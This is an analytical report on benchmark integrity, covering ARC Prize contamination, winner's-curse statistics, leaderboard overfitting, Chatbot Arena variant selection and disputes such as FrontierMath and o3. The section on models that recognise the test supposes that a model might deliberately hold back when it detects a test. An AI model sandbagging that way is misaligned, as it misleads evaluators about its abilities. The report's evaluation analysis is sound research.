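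ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) shows which public puzzles the model solved at each of two reasoning settings. At maximum effort, it solved 114 of 120 (95.0%), compared with 90.4% on the semi-private set, a gap of 4.6 points. At high effort, it solved 109 (90.8%), compared with 88.3%, a gap of 2.5 points. If the rule applied to commercial models, Opus 5 would fail at maximum effort and pass at high effort, even though the setting doesn't affect whether it had seen the public puzzles.

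### When a narrowing gap is a warning

A small gap between public and semi-private scores counts in a new submission's favor, but ARC Prize also watches for gaps that shrink over time, because a leak of the semi-private puzzles can narrow the gap. Everyone can train on the public puzzles, so exposure may already have raised the public scores. Suppose this exposure lets a type of model with a true success rate of 50% score 65% on the public puzzles. If the semi-private puzzles then leak and later models of the same ability score 60% on them, the gap falls from 15 points to 5, even though both scores now overstate what the models can do.

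The gap between public and semi-private scores can also shrink for innocent reasons. A developer might remove public puzzles from the training data, which would lower the public score. Models might also improve until both scores are close to 100%, which leaves hardly any room for a gap. On ARC-AGI-1, Claude 3.5 had a gap of 7 points in 2024, while Opus 5 at maximum effort had a gap of 1.25 points, scoring 98.75% on the public set and 97.5% on the semi-private set.

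In that range, failures are more informative than successes. Opus 5 failed twice as often on the withheld, semi-private puzzles (2.5%) as on the public ones (1.25%). But it failed only two or three of the 100 semi-private puzzles and five of the 400 public ones, far too few to support a conclusion.

To tell a leak from real progress, testers need puzzles that nobody has sent to an outside company. If a system's score rises on the semi-private set but not on fresh puzzles of the same difficulty, a leak is the likely cause. ARC Prize's private set could be used for this comparison with systems that run offline, but testing commercial models on it would expose the puzzles.

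### Are ARC-AGI-3's public games easier or harder?

Suppose a system scores 60% on the public games and 72% on the semi-private ones. The higher semi-private score is normal if the public games are harder, as ARC Prize's testing policy says, but suspicious if they are easier, as the launch paper says.

Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored higher on the public games than on the semi-private ones, which fits the launch paper. ARC Prize said in June that Opus 4.8's semi-private score was lower because the public games were easier by design. However, both models came out after the public games, so exposure to those games could explain some of the difference.

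Opus 5's results are harder to interpret. In July, it scored 30.2% on the semi-private games. According to The Decoder, AI models had by then solved only six of the 25 public games, or 24%, and Opus 5 was the first to solve five of those six. Partial credit on the other games could have raised its public score above 30.2%, so these results don't contradict the launch paper, but they also don't suggest that the semi-private games were much harder for Opus 5.

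Human results can't resolve the question, because ARC Prize has published them game by game only for the public set. ARC Prize reports that the third-placed entrant in a June 2026 prize round found that local checks on the public games did not reliably predict scores on the contest leaderboard, which uses hidden games.

Both descriptions could be true, but of different systems. If the public set has easier opening levels but also a few very hard games, weak models would do better on it and strong models worse. The policy might also reflect newer results from stronger models, or it might contain a mistake. The launch paper's description is better supported for weaker models. For a strong system, a gap in either direction shouldn't count as evidence of contamination until ARC Prize publishes both scores for a range of models under the same harness.

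### Overfitting on knowledge

A model overfits when it learns the details of its training examples instead of a pattern that applies to new ones. Private test sets normally expose this, since those details don't help with unseen items. In their technical report on the 2025 contest, Chollet and colleagues describe a newer form, which they call knowledge-dependent overfitting. A reasoning model can adapt what it has learned to somewhat different puzzles, so if it has trained on a lot of public material and the private puzzles are very similar to the public ones, it can do well on the private puzzles without showing the broad ability that the test is meant to measure.

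ARC Prize thinks that ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 are contaminated, whether by accident or on purpose. Its evidence comes from a test in which it sent Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think puzzles as plain numbers, without mentioning ARC or colours. In its reasoning, the model wrote "Target is Green (3)" and "Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid", which are the colours that ARC uses for 3 and 6. The numbering is arbitrary, so even someone who knew the ten colours but not their numbers would have only a 1 in 90 chance of matching both correctly.

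This is convincing evidence that Gemini 3 had learned about ARC during training. It isn't evidence that the model had seen any semi-private puzzles, since the public ones use the same colours. It also doesn't show how many points the knowledge added to its score, which Chollet and colleagues say they can't measure precisely.

Testers could estimate contamination by replacing the puzzles' digits with unfamiliar symbols, keeping the rules the same, and running the model on both versions. A much lower score on the altered puzzles would suggest that the model relied on the usual format. The comparison would still miss knowledge of the kinds of rule that ARC designers like to use, because both versions would have the same rules.

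In response, the foundation deliberately made the withheld ARC-AGI-3 games unlike the public ones. They use a wider range of mechanics, few of which appear in the public set. This makes practice on the 25 public games less useful, but a company could still generate thousands of different games in the hope of covering the hidden ones.

### Is practising for the test cheating?

Students can practise on old exam papers without cheating. Similarly, a model that has trained on a million ARC-style puzzles and can solve new ones has learned a real skill. Its score is valid if the claim is only that it can solve puzzles of this kind.

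If the result is used to support a broader claim about intelligence, a million practice puzzles count heavily against it under Chollet's definition. The people who set the human baseline had no ARC practice. Definitions based on a range of abilities don't penalise practice in this way, but they still require scores that represent more than the practised tasks, because a system that has learned one style of test may do badly on another.

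Training on puzzles that resemble the test doesn't guarantee a high score. The team that won the 2025 contest openly trained on synthetic puzzles and reached only 24% on the private set, using a small model and limited computing power. A much higher score therefore probably reflects more than this kind of training, although larger companies can generate far more synthetic puzzles.

Results on a different kind of test can show how far a skill extends. In ARC Prize's results table, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 4 Argon have similar scores on the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, 92.5% and 91.3%. On the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, they scored 7.8% and 97.5%. Argon's 97.5% came from a non-standard harness, but it scored 49.8% under the standard one, which is still 42 points ahead of GPT-5.6. A high score on static puzzles evidently doesn't guarantee success at unfamiliar games. The games also require exploration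 and memory, so these results don't show whether GPT-5.6's puzzle score came from practice.

ARC Prize wants its official leaderboard to cover systems that nobody has specially prepared for the test. The Decoder reports that Chollet rules out any harness that contains knowledge of the benchmark's format, but ARC Prize has no reliable way to detect such preparation inside a model. A developer who would break the rule by writing "look for symmetry" in the harness could instead train the model on a million symmetrical puzzles, and ARC Prize might not notice.

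Disclosure would help more than an unenforceable ban. OpenAI said in 2024 that the o3 model tested by ARC Prize had been trained on public ARC puzzles, so readers could take that into account. Disclosures would be more useful if developers also said whether they made synthetic puzzles, roughly how many, and whether they chose them to resemble the test.

### Models that recognise the test

A model can recognise a test without having seen any of its items, as Gemini 3 apparently did. Recognising the test can raise the model's score by helping it work out what sort of rule to look for. It could also lower the score, if the model held back when it detected a test. The score would then understate what the model can do, which matters most to someone who wants to claim that AI lacks an ability.

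Hiding the name of the test, as ARC Prize does with ARC-AGI-3, offers partial protection. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* describes experiments that also withheld the games' identifying codes. A model may still recognize a game by its appearance or its responses to moves.

Testers could measure the effect of having seen a game before by giving a model the same games in their usual form and with new colours, shapes and controls. If the score fell from 70% to 55%, the model might have recognised the usual versions, but the new ones might also be harder to read. Testing people who had never seen either version would help separate these explanations. If they did equally well on both, it would be more likely that the model's score fell because it no longer recognised the games.

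## Choosing winners: leaderboards, prizes and lucky scores

Test scores are noisy, so when many systems take the same test, the one that comes first has usually been lucky as well as good, and its score overstates its true ability. This effect, called the winner's curse, occurs even if the system had never seen the test before, the questions were sound and the marking was perfect.

### How much luck adds

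Suppose ten entries each have a 50% chance of solving any item on a 120-item test. Each score has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, so some entries will land above 50% and some below. If their errors are independent, the best of ten scores will on average be about 1.54 standard errors above the true rate:

50% + 1.54 × 4.56 = 57%

The organisers would correctly report that the winner scored 57%. On 120 new items, though, the winner and the last-placed entry would both score 50% on average.

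The excess grows with the number of entries, but slowly.

| Entries of equal ability | Expected best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% |
| 2 | 52.6% |
| 10 | 57.0% |
| 100 | 61.4% |
| 1,000 | 64.8% |

Real entries rarely have independent errors. Contestants often start from the same open model or last year's winning code, so their entries tend to solve and miss the same items. If every pair of entries has errors that correlate at r, the expected excess is multiplied by √(1 − r). At a correlation of 0.75, it halves, and the best of the ten entries scores about 53.5% on average. At a correlation of 1, all ten entries get the same score, and picking the best adds no excess. That shared score can still be too high or too low, because the items may happen to be unusually easy or hard for all ten entries.

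Entries also differ in ability, and large differences leave less room for luck. If true abilities have a standard deviation of t around the field's average, and each score has a standard error of σ, the best estimate of an entry's ability is

average + (score − average) × t²/(t² + σ²)

In a field that averages 50%, a winner might score 62%. If the entrants' abilities vary by about as much as the noise in their scores, which is 4.6 points, half of the winner's lead over the average is probably luck, and the best estimate of the winner's true score is 56%. If abilities vary by 15 points and the noise is the same, the best estimate is 61%.

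Contamination and the winner's curse can both lead to a lower score on new items. Contamination affects any system that has seen the test, whatever its rank, while the winner's curse affects the entry that finishes first. Organisers can estimate the size of the winner's curse in advance from the number of entries and items.

Selection can also happen within a single score. If a model has an even chance of winning each game and testers keep the better of two runs, its score will average 75%. Zeng and colleagues did a limited form of this when they reran low-scoring games. They used the same rule for a second version of Schema, built on GPT-5.6 Sol, which reached 95.35% on the public games. Another ARC-AGI-3 paper, *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), reports "peak" and "single pass" results separately for its own contest entry, so readers can see how much the best run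 differs from an ordinary one.

### How scores leak a hidden test

Contests usually let teams submit many times and see a score after each attempt. Each score reveals a little about the hidden items, and teams can use the scores to fit their entries to those items without seeing them, which is called adaptive overfitting.

A contestant could do it deliberately on a test of 120 yes-or-no questions, with no knowledge of the subject:

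1. Submit 101 sets of random answers and write down each score.
2. Reverse all the answers in any set that scored below 50%. Every set now scores at least 50%, and the average is about 53.6%.
3. Answer each question with the majority vote of the 101 sets.

The final submission would score about 77% on this test but 50% on new questions, because the contestant has learned only which guesses happened to be right.

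Honest teams can do a milder version of the same thing by accident. They change their program, submit it, and keep the change if the score goes up. Some of the changes they keep are real improvements, but others help only on the hidden items. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) say this step-by-step adaptation is what makes an accurate leaderboard so hard to maintain.

Random answers wouldn't work on ARC puzzles, because a random grid is almost never right. But a team can still learn from leaderboard scores which settings suit the hidden puzzles or games. Two of the three winners of ARC Prize's June 2026 milestone awards for ARC-AGI-3 had built programs with features they could switch on and off. Md Boktiar Mahbub Murad, who placed third, got his best score with all the extra features off. Murad also found that results on the public games didn't predict the real score. When practice items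 don't predict the real score, the leaderboard becomes the best available guide for choosing settings, and teams have more reason to fit their entries to it.

### Remedies

Limiting submissions slows the leak, but less effectively if one contestant can open several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates how many test items a leaderboard needs to keep its error below ε when a participant holds M accounts. Even with the protective method described below, the number grows roughly in proportion to M/ε³. Ten accounts therefore require about ten times as many items as one, and halving the permitted error requires about eight times as many. A benchmark with 120 hand-made puzzles falls far short of the number needed.

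Organisers can also make the feedback coarser. In Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, a team's displayed score changes only when a new submission beats its previous best by more than a set margin, and the new score is rounded to the nearest multiple of that margin. Suppose the margin is three points and the team's displayed best is 51%. If a submission scores 53%, the display stays at 51%, so the team can't tell whether the submission was slightly better, equal or much worse. If it scores 55%, the display changes to 54%.

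The majority-vote trick fails against this rule because nearly all of the random submissions would return no new information. Blum and Hardt proved guarantees for the Ladder and also tested it on real submissions from a contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* concludes that something like the Ladder is unavoidable. The drawback is that honest teams can't see small improvements either, and a good entry may consist of several of them.

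A simpler method is for the organisers to report scores on one hidden set during the contest and rank the entries on a separate final set when it ends. Teams can't adapt to the final set, because they get no feedback from it. If a team picked its entry because of a lucky score on the first set, that luck won't carry over. But the winner's curse still applies to the final ranking, because the organisers again pick the highest of many scores.

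For that, they need to know how uncertain the gap between two entries is. Both entries took the same items, so only the items on which they differ matter. If entry A solved b items that B missed, B solved c items that A missed, and the test has n items, the gap is (b − c)/n and its standard error is approximately

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

If system A leads system B by five points on a 120-item test, it solved six more items. If A solved ten items that B missed and B solved four that A missed, the standard error of the lead is 3.1 points, and the lead could easily be luck. If A solved everything B did and six more, the standard error is 2.0 points, and the lead is about 2.5 times that. The published totals can be the same in both cases, so organisers need to release results item by item, or at least the number of items each system solved that the other missed.

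When the confidence interval for the difference between two scores includes zero, organisers can declare a tie. Ties make ranking awkward, since A may tie with B and B with C while A clearly beats C. Sponsors also like to have one winner. Naming one is reasonable for a prize, since everyone agreed to the rules and the money has to be awarded, but a lead of half a puzzle is almost no evidence about which method is better. To find out, organisers could run the leading entries again on new items.

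### From entry to award in the ARC Prize

The ARC Prize contest uses several of these remedies. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* gives the rules for the 2026 puzzle track, and the foundation's 2026 overview covers the conditions common to all tracks. An entry went through these stages:

1. The team submitted its program to Kaggle, which ran it without internet access and within fixed hardware limits. Frieder's ARC-AGI-2 system, for example, ran for twelve hours on four graphics cards.
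2. The program gave its two permitted answers for each test grid. One run covered all 240 hidden tasks, semi-private and private, as Case and Danger (2026) explain in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*.
3. Kaggle's leaderboard showed the team its semi-private score. People call this the public leaderboard because anyone can read it, but the tasks behind it are not the public set.
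4. Submissions closed on 2 November. Teams then had to publish their code under a licence that lets anyone reuse it before they could learn their official private scores.
5. ARC Prize ranked the teams by private score and announced the results on 4 December. First prize also depended on an interview and on the type of solution.

In 2025, ARC Prize introduced the single private scoring and the requirement to publish first, along with changes to score reporting that it said would reduce overfitting. Besides making teams share their code, publishing first prevents them from waiting for their private score and then deciding whether the result is good enough to reveal.

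The leaderboard still gave detailed feedback. Frieder's best ARC-AGI-2 submission showed 87.22%, which is 104⅔ tasks out of 120. A score that precise can reveal a change in one test grid of one puzzle. The Ladder would have hidden such changes, so the 2026 contest relied on its final set to correct for any overfitting.

That set protects against feedback only while it stays unused. If ARC Prize ranked the 2025 and 2026 entries on the same 120 private tasks, a little information passed from one year to the next. Teams in 2026 could start from code that had won in 2025, and some of that code won partly because it suited those tasks. Case and Danger, for instance, combined their program with the 2025 winner, NVARC. This leak comes from a handful of published scores, so it probably reveals much less than thousands of leaderboard submissions do.

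### The 2026 results

The contest grew almost sixfold in a year. The figures below come from ARC Prize (2024) for the first year, Chollet and colleagues for the second, and Faisal for the third. The third year had two Kaggle competitions instead of one.

| Year | Teams | Entries | Entries per team | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1,430 | 17,789 | 12.4 | 55.5% (ARC-AGI-1) |
| 2025 | 1,455 | 15,154 | 10.4 | 24.0% (ARC-AGI-2) |
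| 2026 | 8,466 | 98,208 | 11.6 | 91.25% (ARC-AGI-2), 72.56% (ARC-AGI-3) |

With an average of about 12 entries per team, luck can affect the leaderboard. If a team submitted 12 versions of a program that each solved half the puzzles on average, with independent errors, the highest score would be about 57%.

Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won the ARC-AGI-2 track with 91.25% on the private tasks, and Tufa Labs came second. The order was reversed in the ARC-AGI-3 track, which Tufa Labs won with 72.56%. Chen received about $450,000 for the top score and a paper. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) describes Chen's award as the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize. ARC Prize awarded nearly $1 million of the $2 million on offer, and nobody claimed the $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3.

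Luck can't account for the rise from 24% to 91%, because a system with a true rate of 24% would have no realistic chance of scoring 91% on 120 tasks, however many times people tried. Luck is also unlikely to have put the same two teams, out of thousands, in the top two places of both tracks.

Luck could more easily have decided which of the top two teams came first. Four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2, so second place was at most 6.25 points behind Chen. If the two results are independent, a 6.25-point gap is about 1.5 standard errors, too little to be confident that Chen's system is better. Comparing the two systems item by item might show that it is. But if all four teams had true success rates of 88% and independent errors, the best of them would on average score about 91%. Under the March rules, first prize was worth $425,000 and second prize $50,000.

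A lucky score can also pass a fixed threshold. A system with a true success rate of 82% has about a 23% chance of solving at least 102 of 120 puzzles, enough to reach an 85% threshold. If five such systems entered and their errors were independent, there would be about a 73% chance that at least one would pass.

The reported awards also differ from the rules. In March, ARC Prize offered a $200,000 bonus to the first eligible solution to reach 85%, but Faisal reports that the four teams above 85% shared $150,000. ARC Prize had reserved the right to issue more or fewer awards, so it may have changed the terms. Sharing the bonus fits the evidence better than giving it all to one team, because the test can hardly distinguish between the entries.

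### Public and private scores of the same entry

If teams have overfitted to the leaderboard, their scores should drop on the private set. Leaderboard luck and any difference in difficulty between the two sets also affect the size of the drop.

For ARC-AGI-3, Frieder's best submission scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard, while the winning final score was 72.56%. If Frieder's submission counted in the final ranking, its score must have fallen by at least three points, whichever team it belonged to. Three points is less than two of the 55 games, a difference that chance could easily produce. The ARC-AGI-2 scores don't show whether Frieder's score fell there too, because Chen's winning 91.25% is higher than Frieder's 87.22%.

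ARC Prize's 2025 results page lists the third-placed team, MindsAI, at 12.6% on the private tasks, but a summary further down the page gives its ARC-AGI-2 score as 15.42%. If the higher figure is the leaderboard score, the team scored 2.8 points lower on the private tasks, a drop of between three and four puzzles. That is about a fifth of its leaderboard score, but less than one standard error of the difference between its scores on the two sets.

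Neither case suggests heavy overfitting, but two entries are a small sample, and both did well enough to appear in a paper or on a winners' page. Entries whose scores dropped sharply on the private set would be less likely to appear there. A table with both scores for every team would avoid that bias and show whether the teams with the most submissions had the largest drops.

Until then, comparing one team's leaderboard score with another's private score can mislead. Case and Danger's combined system scored 31.53% on the 2026 leaderboard, and NVARC had won the year before with 24.0% on the private tasks. The 7.5-point gap probably includes both a real gain from adding Case and Danger's program and the effect of any difference between the two sets of tasks. Case and Danger also compare scores from different sets when they describe their own program's 13.33% on the public tasks as on a par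 with the top three private scores of 2025. Their score was above MindsAI's 12.6% and below the other two.

### Private testing in Chatbot Arena

A company can also enter many versions of a model and publish only the best one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) investigated this practice on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into a score for each model. On this scale, a 50-point lead means people would prefer the higher-scoring model about 57% of the time.

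The site let companies test variants privately and withdraw the ones they didn't want to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* counted 27 private variants that Meta tested before it released its Llama 4 models. In a simulation, testing 20 variants and keeping the best raised the highest score by about 50 points compared with no private testing. In another, a model family with a lower average score overtook a better one because its developer could choose among several variants while the competitor submitted just one.

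How much of a 50-point gain is luck depends on how many votes each variant gets and how much the variants differ. For luck to add 50 points when all 20 are equally good, each score would need a standard error of about 27 points, which corresponds to roughly 170 votes per variant against evenly matched opponents. With 3,000 votes each, luck would add about 12 points. A larger gain would mean that voters really preferred some variants to others.

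That possibility is the best defence of private testing. A developer who tries 20 variants and releases the one people like best has improved the product, and the higher score is partly deserved. This defence holds only if the developer releases the version it tested. Even then, the ranking can mislead readers who use it to compare two developers' methods, if one tested 20 variants and the other tested one. Choosing variants by Arena votes also adapts the product to the tastes of Arena voters, who may prefer a longer or friendlier answer to a more accurate one.

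The site could remove the luck from the chosen variant's score by discarding the votes from private testing and collecting new ones after release. The variant would keep any real advantage. Publishing the number of variants each company had tried would let readers judge the remaining advantage. Removing the option to withdraw variants would go further, but it would discourage companies from testing early versions in public.

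ARC Prize's contest rules require a team to commit to publication before it sees the result that counts, whereas a developer testing privately on the Arena could see its result first and withhold it if it was disappointing.

### When the benchmarks compete

In March 2026, Google DeepMind and Kaggle opened a contest to design benchmarks. Burnell and Kelly invited people to submit tests for the five abilities that existing benchmarks covered worst, with a separate track for each. The prizes totalled $200,000, with $10,000 for each of the top two entries in every track and $25,000 for each of the four best overall. Entrants could submit from 17 March to 16 April, and the organisers planned to announce the winners on 1 June.

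Turn Bench, which its co-creator describes in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, won a prize in the executive functions track. In one set of games, the player spends each turn either gathering resources or building a farm that will produce them later, and the goal changes partway through. In the other, the player fights battles with a team of three creatures whose strengths and weaknesses are hidden, and the rules or the opponent's behaviour may change. There are eight variants, with 100 scenarios each.

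In one game, Anthropic's Claude Haiku spent five days building a farm it could no longer finish in time. It wrote that this had been a critical mistake, then kept building. This looks like a lapse in flexibility or planning, which an ordinary arithmetic test would not have exposed.

To save money, the program ends a farm game and awards a win as soon as the model changes strategy correctly, because models that did so almost always went on to win. This is a sensible way to measure whether a model notices that its plan needs to change, but it gives too much credit if the game is also meant to measure carrying out the new plan, which is part of executive function too.

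The human evidence is also limited. Five people tried the battle games, and all found them trivial. Even if the five were a random sample and had won every game, that result would be compatible with as few as 55% of people being able to do the same. The framework behind the contest calls for a large, demographically representative sample of adults, which few entrants could recruit in a month.

According to the winning post, a good test should either closely match the setting in which people will use the model or give stable results when the instructions and context change. The post acknowledges that Turn Bench does neither. It also questions whether the models performed as well as they could, since different instructions can produce different scores.

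Another entry in the same track, described in *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026*, asked models to plan employees' shifts. Ordinary scheduling software can compute the best possible timetable, so the benchmark scores each answer from 0 to 100 against that timetable. The average score across all models fell from 81.5 on small problems to 28.6 on large ones, which had up to 3,360 slots to fill.

This entry has a much firmer answer key than most tests of planning. Its designer says it isolates planning, but that is less certain. A model could lose points on a large timetable by losing track of a long list, and a person without software might do no better. The ranking also depends on how scores for different problem sizes are combined. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 averaged 71.4 and Google's much smaller Gemma 4 31B averaged 71.1, but Gemma scored higher on both the small and the large problems and would lead if large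 problems counted double.

Judges had about six weeks between the deadline and the planned announcement, long enough to check answer keys, run a do-nothing or random player, and reword the instructions and see whether the rankings hold. They could also have checked convergent validity by comparing how the same models ranked on different entries in a track, such as Turn Bench and the scheduling test. They did not have enough time to find out whether a score predicts performance in real work, or to test a representative sample of people on every promising entry.

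Benchmark contests are subject to a form of the winner's curse, because designers look for tasks that models fail, and a task can look hard by chance. Suppose a designer tests a model ten times on each of 20 games and keeps the game with the lowest score. If the model's true success rate is 70% on every game, its score on the chosen game will average about 42%. Turn Bench's creator chose its games after trying many designs, and they proved hard for some leading models. The benchmark has 100 scenarios per variant, so chance affects the final scores much less, provided they come from new runs rather than the trials used to choose the design.

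In November 2026, Google DeepMind opened another contest, this one for Humanity's First Exam, its benchmark of elementary questions. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that it runs for three weeks and offers $50,000 for tasks that leading models still fail. A prize for such tasks attracts faulty questions as well as hard ones, as happened with Humanity's Last Exam. Faults are easier to catch in elementary questions, since almost anyone can check, for example, how many mugs in a picture are steaming. Judges can guard against chance failures by rerunning each submitted task several times on several models before they count it.

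## Independent verification and disputed results

Companies and test-makers usually have something to gain from the scores they publish. AI companies use high scores to sell their models, and test-makers want their tests to matter. Most readers can't rerun a test themselves, so they look for a result from someone independent. People use that word for many different arrangements, and five questions help to tell them apart:

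- Who paid for the test? A test-maker that hopes for another donation has a reason not to offend the donor.
- Who owns the items? The owner can study them, practise on them or forbid others to use them.
- Who ran the model? The tester chooses the settings and can try again after a disappointing run.
- Who can withhold the result? If poor results stay private, the published ones give too good an impression, even if each is accurate.
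- Who hears a complaint? A test-maker that judges complaints about its own test has a reason to reject them.

EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that OpenAI reported no score for Astra on GDPval, a test of professional work. The score would have been relevant to OpenAI's claim of an "AGI era", because its definition of AGI includes a standard for economically valuable work. Readers can't tell whether OpenAI ran the test, and the missing score doesn't show that Astra did badly.

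### ARC Prize's rules

ARC Prize writes its own items and runs the models itself, so outside influence is most likely to come through its funding. It takes donations from individuals, foundations and AI companies, and says in its testing policy that it names every donor publicly. Donors get no privileged access to withheld items and no say over what it tests, how it tests or when it publishes. In November 2025, ARC Prize announced that five AI companies were sponsoring ARC-AGI-3's development and had agreed to the standard testing policy.

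Disclosure lets outsiders look for favouritism, for instance by checking whether ARC Prize tests donors' models sooner or at more settings than other companies' models. It doesn't make ARC Prize less dependent on this money.

ARC Prize's board members and staff must declare any interest in a company whose models it tests, such as shares, an advisory role, or a past or prospective job. They must then stay out of decisions about testing that company's models or publishing the results.

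A panel of academics reviews ARC Prize's testing methods, the security of its test items and its policy. ARC Prize said in 2025 that the panel would audit its verification process, but the current policy describes a high-level review that doesn't cover every result. The panel could therefore approve a spending limit of $10,000 per run without knowing that the Astra runs had exceeded it.

ARC Prize promises to publish results within 30 days of finishing a test or, for a model that isn't public yet, within 30 days of its release. This stops a company from hiding a poor score for a model it sells. The policy sets no deadline for a model the company never releases, so a developer could still have several versions tested and release only the best, as Meta did on Chatbot Arena.

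ARC Prize investigates if it suspects that someone has targeted its withheld items or manipulated a result. Its board, advised by the panel, recommends what to do. Penalties range from removing the score with a public note to a permanent ban.

The policy has no comparable procedure for complaints against ARC Prize itself. OpenAI complained about the standard harness in a public article in July 2026. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize defended its standardised approach, but in September ARC Prize tested Astra under both harnesses and promised to report both in future. Public pressure may have contributed to the change, but a small research team would find it harder to attract that much attention.

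### OpenAI's stake in FrontierMath

Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in November 2024, and OpenAI soon reported a score on it for its o3 model. Few people knew then that OpenAI had paid for the problems. Criticism of OpenAI had reached the business press by 21 January 2025, in Meyer's (2025) *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirmed that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them and could see both the questions and the solutions, apart from a planned holdout set. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

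Epoch AI also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. It asked before the November launch but received permission only shortly before OpenAI announced o3 in December. It then named OpenAI as a partner without explaining who owned the problems or who could see them. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know about the arrangement. The contract would have let Epoch AI tell them that an AI company was the sponsor. Epoch AI acknowledged that it should have communicated more openly.

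As a remedy, Epoch AI set aside 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. It also promised to tell future contributors about funding and access before they took part.

The holdout set makes it harder to score well by copying solutions, but it is too small to expose a modest advantage from having them. Suppose a model scores 35% on the 250 problems whose solutions OpenAI has and 25% on the 50 whose solutions it lacks. That ten-point gap is only about 1.5 standard errors, so it could be due to chance. OpenAI could also have its own mathematicians solve the 50 problems.

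Nobody showed that OpenAI's access had raised any score. Epoch AI didn't say in its clarification whether OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems. Even without training on them, a company can test each new version of a model on the problems and keep the changes that raise its score. Competitors couldn't do this without OpenAI's permission.

### Two versions of o3

On 20 December 2024, ARC Prize announced that a preview version of OpenAI's o3 had scored 76% on ARC-AGI-1, and 88% with far more computing power. The version that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored lower in ARC Prize's tests, at about 53% with medium reasoning effort.

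The 23-point drop was too large to be chance, since it is more than three standard errors on 100 puzzles. ARC Prize explained that the two models were different. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* quotes ARC Prize as saying that OpenAI had tuned the public model for chat and product use, and that every released version used less computing power than the one ARC Prize had tested. Both sets of scores could therefore be correct, but only the April results were for a model the public could use.

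Epoch AI's own test of o3 on FrontierMath gave a lower score than OpenAI had reported. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a more powerful internal harness, more computing power, or an older set of 180 problems instead of the newer set of 290 that Epoch AI used.

Changing the set of problems can change a model's score substantially. If the larger set contained the smaller one, a model that solved 45 of the original 180 problems and none of the other 110 would score 25% on the smaller set and 15.5% on the larger one. Anyone with OpenAI's results for each problem could rescore the model on the problems common to both sets.

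The other argument was about OpenAI training the preview on public ARC puzzles, which some people saw as preparing for the exam. The rules allowed this, since ARC Prize publishes its training puzzles for this purpose, and the preview's score came from withheld puzzles. But the score alone doesn't show how much the training helped. To measure that, testers would need a copy of the preview without this training, which only OpenAI could supply.

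### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In June 2025, Guan Wang and colleagues at Sapient, a Singapore research company, published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a brain-inspired network that preceded the Tiny Recursive Model. They reported that HRM, which has 27 million parameters, scored 41% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. They attributed the score to its design, in which a slow module plans and a fast one works out the details. The paper attracted millions of views on social media.

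ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* describes two kinds of check. In the first, HRM scored 32% on withheld ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 2% on withheld ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. ARC Prize considered the nine-point drop on ARC-AGI-1 at the high end of normal variation. It had expected a system overfitted to the public puzzles to score 10% or less.

The second check was to change or remove one component at a time and measure the effect on the public score, a method researchers call ablation. ARC Prize found the following:

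- Replacing the slow and fast modules with an ordinary network of the same size cost at most about five points. HRM also used more computing than its replacement, which may explain part of the difference.
- HRM repeatedly revises its draft answer in an outer loop that the paper had said little about. Allowing one revision instead of none added 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score.
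- The loop mattered mainly during training. A network trained with up to 16 passes scored over 15 points higher than one trained with a single pass, even when both had only one pass to answer.
- Training on only the example grids of the 400 evaluation puzzles, with 560 other puzzles left out, lowered the score from 41% to 31%. Most of HRM's ability therefore came from studying the examples for the puzzles it was about to solve. It never saw the answers.
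- The paper used 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle, but 300 gave almost the same score.

The score largely held up, but the explanation for it changed. Anyone who wants to build on the result would gain little from copying the two modules without the loop.

Ablation can mislead when two components do the same job. Suppose a system scores 20% with neither component, 40% with either one and 40% with both. Removing one at a time would suggest that both are useless. ARC Prize reduced this risk by varying several parts of HRM over a range of values, but it couldn't test every combination. It also didn't have time to train HRM separately on each puzzle, which would have shown how much training on some puzzles improves results on others. It guessed that HRM trained this way would score close to the 21% of an earlier method that also trains on each puzzle separately.

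Konstantin Schürholt, who led the analysis, worked at Ndea, an AI laboratory that ARC Prize's co-founders François Chollet and Mike Knoop also founded. Ndea was developing its own approach to AI, so the people behind the analysis had some interest in which methods looked promising. ARC Prize's current conflict rule covers interests in a company being tested but doesn't mention interests in its competitors.

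Open code is a good safeguard. ARC Prize published its modified version of HRM's code so that others could repeat the experiments. It later released the network it had used to verify the Tiny Recursive Model. Roye-Azar and colleagues used that network to investigate one of the questions ARC Prize had left open, how much each puzzle's identifier matters.

### Claude Fable 5 and the 30-day rule

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it required the right to keep every user's prompts and outputs for 30 days. ARC Prize requires zero data retention. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on the model and said it would publish results if it could test without handing over its questions.

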